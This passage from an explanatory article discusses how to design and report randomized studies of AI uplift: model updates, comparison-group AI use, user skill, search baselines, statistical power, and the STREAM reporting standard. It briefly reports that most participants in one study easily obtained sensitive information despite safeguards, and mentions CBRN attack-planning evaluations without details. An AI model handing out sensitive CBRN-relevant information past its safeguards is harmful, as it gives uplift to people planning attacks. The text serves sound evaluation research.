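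Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Internal validity is whether the AI caused the difference between the groups. Construct validity is whether the study compared what it was supposed to compare. External validity is whether the result applies to other people, places and times. Fixes that protect one kind of validity often weaken another.

### Updates during the study

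One researcher's team found that a model they planned to test had started refusing more requests, although its name hadn't changed. They could no longer access the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues consider this kind of change the only problem on their list that is specific to language models, since a drug stays the same throughout a trial.

Suppose the hospital runs a six-month study and the supplier updates the assistant after four months. If the assistant adds 2 points to clinicians' accuracy before the update and 8 points after it, the average gain over the study will be 4 points, which doesn't match either version. The hospital can still conclude that having the assistant caused the gain if everyone gets the update at once, but that conclusion becomes doubtful if some clinicians get it earlier than others.

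The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee researchers a fixed, exactly named version until the study ends. But ordinary users will be getting updates, so the longer the study lasts, the less the fixed version resembles what people use. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues instead let the models change, giving participants OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Their result describes access to whatever three leading companies offered that summer, which is realistic for a novice, but nobody can attribute the result to one model.

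### Participants who use AI when they shouldn't

Patients in a drug trial's comparison group usually can't get the drug, but people in an AI study's comparison group may have a chatbot on their phones. If they use it, the study will underestimate the effect of AI.

In the online experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), about 13% of the people assigned to work without AI seem to have used it. The researchers checked participants who left the experiment's web page during the task. They found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of this group and sudden jumps in word count for another 7%. Someone who used AI on a phone would not have left the page, so the true share could be higher. Some people given the AI assistant didn't use it, which narrowed the difference in AI use between the groups further, to about 70 percentage points.

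An evaluator can roughly correct for this:

effect of using AI ≈ difference in results between groups / difference in AI use between groups

If the group with AI scores 7 points higher and its rate of AI use is 70 percentage points higher, using AI adds about 10 points (7 ÷ 0.7) for the people whose use depended on their group. This assumes that being in the AI group affects results only by making people use AI. The correction can't restore the precision lost when people don't follow the rules, so this study needs about twice as many participants as one in which everyone does.

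*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating the uncorrected difference as the main result and the corrected one as a check. The uncorrected difference may also be more relevant to an employer, because it shows what an official assistant adds when some people already use AI on their own.

Researchers can also try to prevent the problem. Hong and colleagues kept the two groups in separate rooms and gave participants laptops and phones, with AI sites unavailable to the comparison group. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 people in that group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. But these controls made the trial less realistic. Participants couldn't email, message or post questions on forums, so a novice who would normally have asked someone for help had to manage alone.

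Paying participants for good results creates a similar conflict. It makes them try as hard as people with a real goal would, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. Some researchers suggest an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing any pay.

At the hospital, a clinician with the old version might ask a colleague who has the new one. Assigning a single version to each department would reduce this, but the hospital would need more clinicians to get an equally precise comparison.

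### Users who differ in skill and improve

Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little from a good model today and much more after six months of practice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users do with a model now and how well they will do a few years after its release. A study of today's users measures only the first, and a difference in AI skill between the groups can distort that measurement.

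Practice can also make an upgrade look better than it is. Suppose the hospital's clinicians were right 80% of the time with the old version in January and are right 85% of the time with the new one in July. If the hospital also tests them with the old version in July and they are right 83% of the time, the upgrade added only 2 of the 5 points, and the other 3 probably came from practice or other changes since January. The hospital can run this check only if the supplier still offers the old version.

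Training can make participants' skills more equal. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to groups. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, that training only the AI group might teach that group something about the task itself. The study would then attribute the benefit of that training to the model. Most of the researchers they interviewed thought participants in safety tests should be trained or experienced users, because the aim is to find out how much help a model could give. But trained participants may do better than ordinary users, so the hospital should give participants the same training it would give all its clinicians with the new version.

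Evaluators can also measure participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance it between the groups. According to the 2026 guidelines, testing whether the AI helps skilled users more than unskilled ones takes about four times as many people as testing for the average effect.

People's expectations also change. In the biology trial, participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants inevitably know whether they have an AI, so their expectations of it may affect how hard they try. A hospital comparing two versions of an AI can largely avoid this problem by not telling clinicians which one they have, as long as the two look alike.

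### Search engines that include AI

Many studies compare a model with "the internet", but search engines now show AI-written answers. Suppose clinicians are right 72% of the time with a search engine that has no AI features, 78% with an ordinary search engine and 80% with a new assistant. The assistant's uplift is 8 points over search without AI and 2 points over ordinary search. The 2 points matter more to a hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant, since its clinicians can already use ordinary search. The 8 points are closer to the total effect of AI on clinicians' decisions.

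An evaluator who always uses the current internet as the baseline may find a small uplift every time, even as the total effect becomes very large. One of the researchers called this the "boiling frog" problem. The changing baseline damages external validity because readers may compare uplift figures from different years. An unclear baseline also damages construct validity because it is unclear what the AI's effect is measured against.

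Paskov and colleagues report proposals for standard baselines in common settings. Some studies already restrict their comparison group to something like the internet of 2023, and Hong and colleagues removed AI answers from search results. These restrictions make the baseline more stable, but it becomes less realistic each year, and they can't remove all the AI-written text on ordinary websites. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by publishing each group's results as well as the difference between the groups.

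Shared task libraries would make those results easier to compare, because different teams could give people the same tasks in different years. Teams could also share the work of designing good tasks. But a fixed task covers only some of the ways to reach a goal, and a model that doesn't help with one way may still help with another. Tasks can also become too easy as models improve, or their answers can appear online.

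### Describing how people use AI, or measuring an effect

Even with a sound comparison, a study may be too small to detect an effect. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that significance tests don't make sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in ability and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail where participants make mistakes and how they use the AI.

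The pilot study had ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory biology. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. They had two tries to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless protein. Four people with o1 completed the work, as did three people without it. With only five people in each group, that difference of one person was not statistically significant. It would have had to be at least four.

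The observations were more useful. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A trial that recorded only success or failure would not have shown this. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which let them observe the later steps but made the completion rates a poor measure of what people could do by themselves.

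The 2026 guidelines recommend nearly the opposite on sample size. They advise a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early mistakes could mislead a young field. They also advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 is then as follows.

| People per group | At the 5% level | At the 0.5% level |
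|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34% | 10% |
| 55 (the median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample) | 55% | 24% |
| 98 | 80% | 50% |
| 166 | 95% | 80% |

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 30 people per group, a result can reach the 0.5% significance level only if the measured effect is above about 0.7 standard deviations, so a true effect of 0.4 would look almost twice as large when detected. The guidelines draw on long experience in medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies.

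The two positions are closer than they seem. The guidelines also recommend interviews and chat logs, and Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better, all else being equal. The evaluator's needs depend on how they will use the result.

A small descriptive study is enough to discover common problems. If a misleading instruction affects one user in five, watching ten users gives an 89% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Such a study is a good way to improve a product, design a larger trial or write new benchmark questions, but it can't show how common the problem is or whether the AI helps overall. Observing rare events takes many more people. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest about 100 participants to observe something that happens 1% of the time, but that gives only a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 300 participants.

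Statistical power matters when someone will act on a claim about the size of an effect, especially a claim that a model gives no meaningful help. Romero-Severson and colleagues based part of their argument on such studies not deciding whether a model could go ahead, which is no longer always true. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon used to decide on safeguards for an unreleased model. Its 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks without carrying out any part of them.

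The researchers set their rule beforehand. The model had to raise experts' ratings of the plans by at least 10% of the scale, and the rise had to be statistically significant, both when people wrote a new plan and when they improved an existing one. Only the radiological plans met the rule. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test.

Even this study was fairly small for some of its conclusions. In each of the four fields, about 45 people wrote a new plan with the model and about 90 without it. With groups of that size, the study had less than a 60% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations at the 5% level, before correcting for testing many ratings. The results are better evidence of uplift in the radiological field than of its absence in the others. To support a claim of no meaningful uplift, evaluators should decide in advance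 how large an uplift would matter and check that the confidence interval excludes it. The biology trial's interval, for example, included a doubling of the success rate.

The hospital can choose between two acceptable versions without a statistically significant result, as the EVSI calculation showed. But it should still report the uncertainty, so that nobody later treats its best guess as proof.

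### What a report must state

A later evaluator can judge whether an old result still applies only if the report describes the conditions of the study. STREAM, the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, and a report has to meet all of them to count as fully transparent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with these criteria. STREAM has only provisional advice on human studies, in an appendix, so an evaluator has to combine that advice with the benchmark criteria that also apply to human studies.

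| What the report should state | What a later evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its tools and safeguards, and the date of any update | Is the model in use still the same? |
| Who took part, their experience with AI and any training | Are today's users more skilled? |
| What the comparison group could use, including AI in search engines | Do people without the model now have better tools? |
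| How researchers looked for rule-breaking, and how much they found | Could the study have underestimated the effect? |
| The time and pay that participants received | Would real users try as hard? |
| Each group's results, with their uncertainty | Could the study have missed an effect that matters? |
| Which result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the researchers set this beforehand | Would newer evidence change it? |

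Safeguards are easy to overlook. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards, but nearly 90% of their participants still reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. Without these details, a reader couldn't tell whether low uplift came from a weak model or a capable one that refused to answer.

STREAM also asks developers to predict how much a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For models with published weights, the period is 12 to 24 months. Once that period has passed, or if users have improved more than the developer predicted, an evaluator has a reason to doubt the original conclusion.

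STREAM covers only how clearly a developer reports a study, so a weak study can still meet every criterion. But a clear report makes weaknesses easier to find. The 2026 guidelines suggest checking that the main finding fits into one sentence that names the people, the task, the AI, the comparison, the effect with its uncertainty, and the period. The hospital might write that, among 60 clinicians with at least six months' experience of the old version, having the new version instead raised accuracy on difficult cases by 3 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 5) over eight weeks. A colleague reading this a year later would know that the finding doesn't cover newly hired clinicians, easy cases or any version released since the study.
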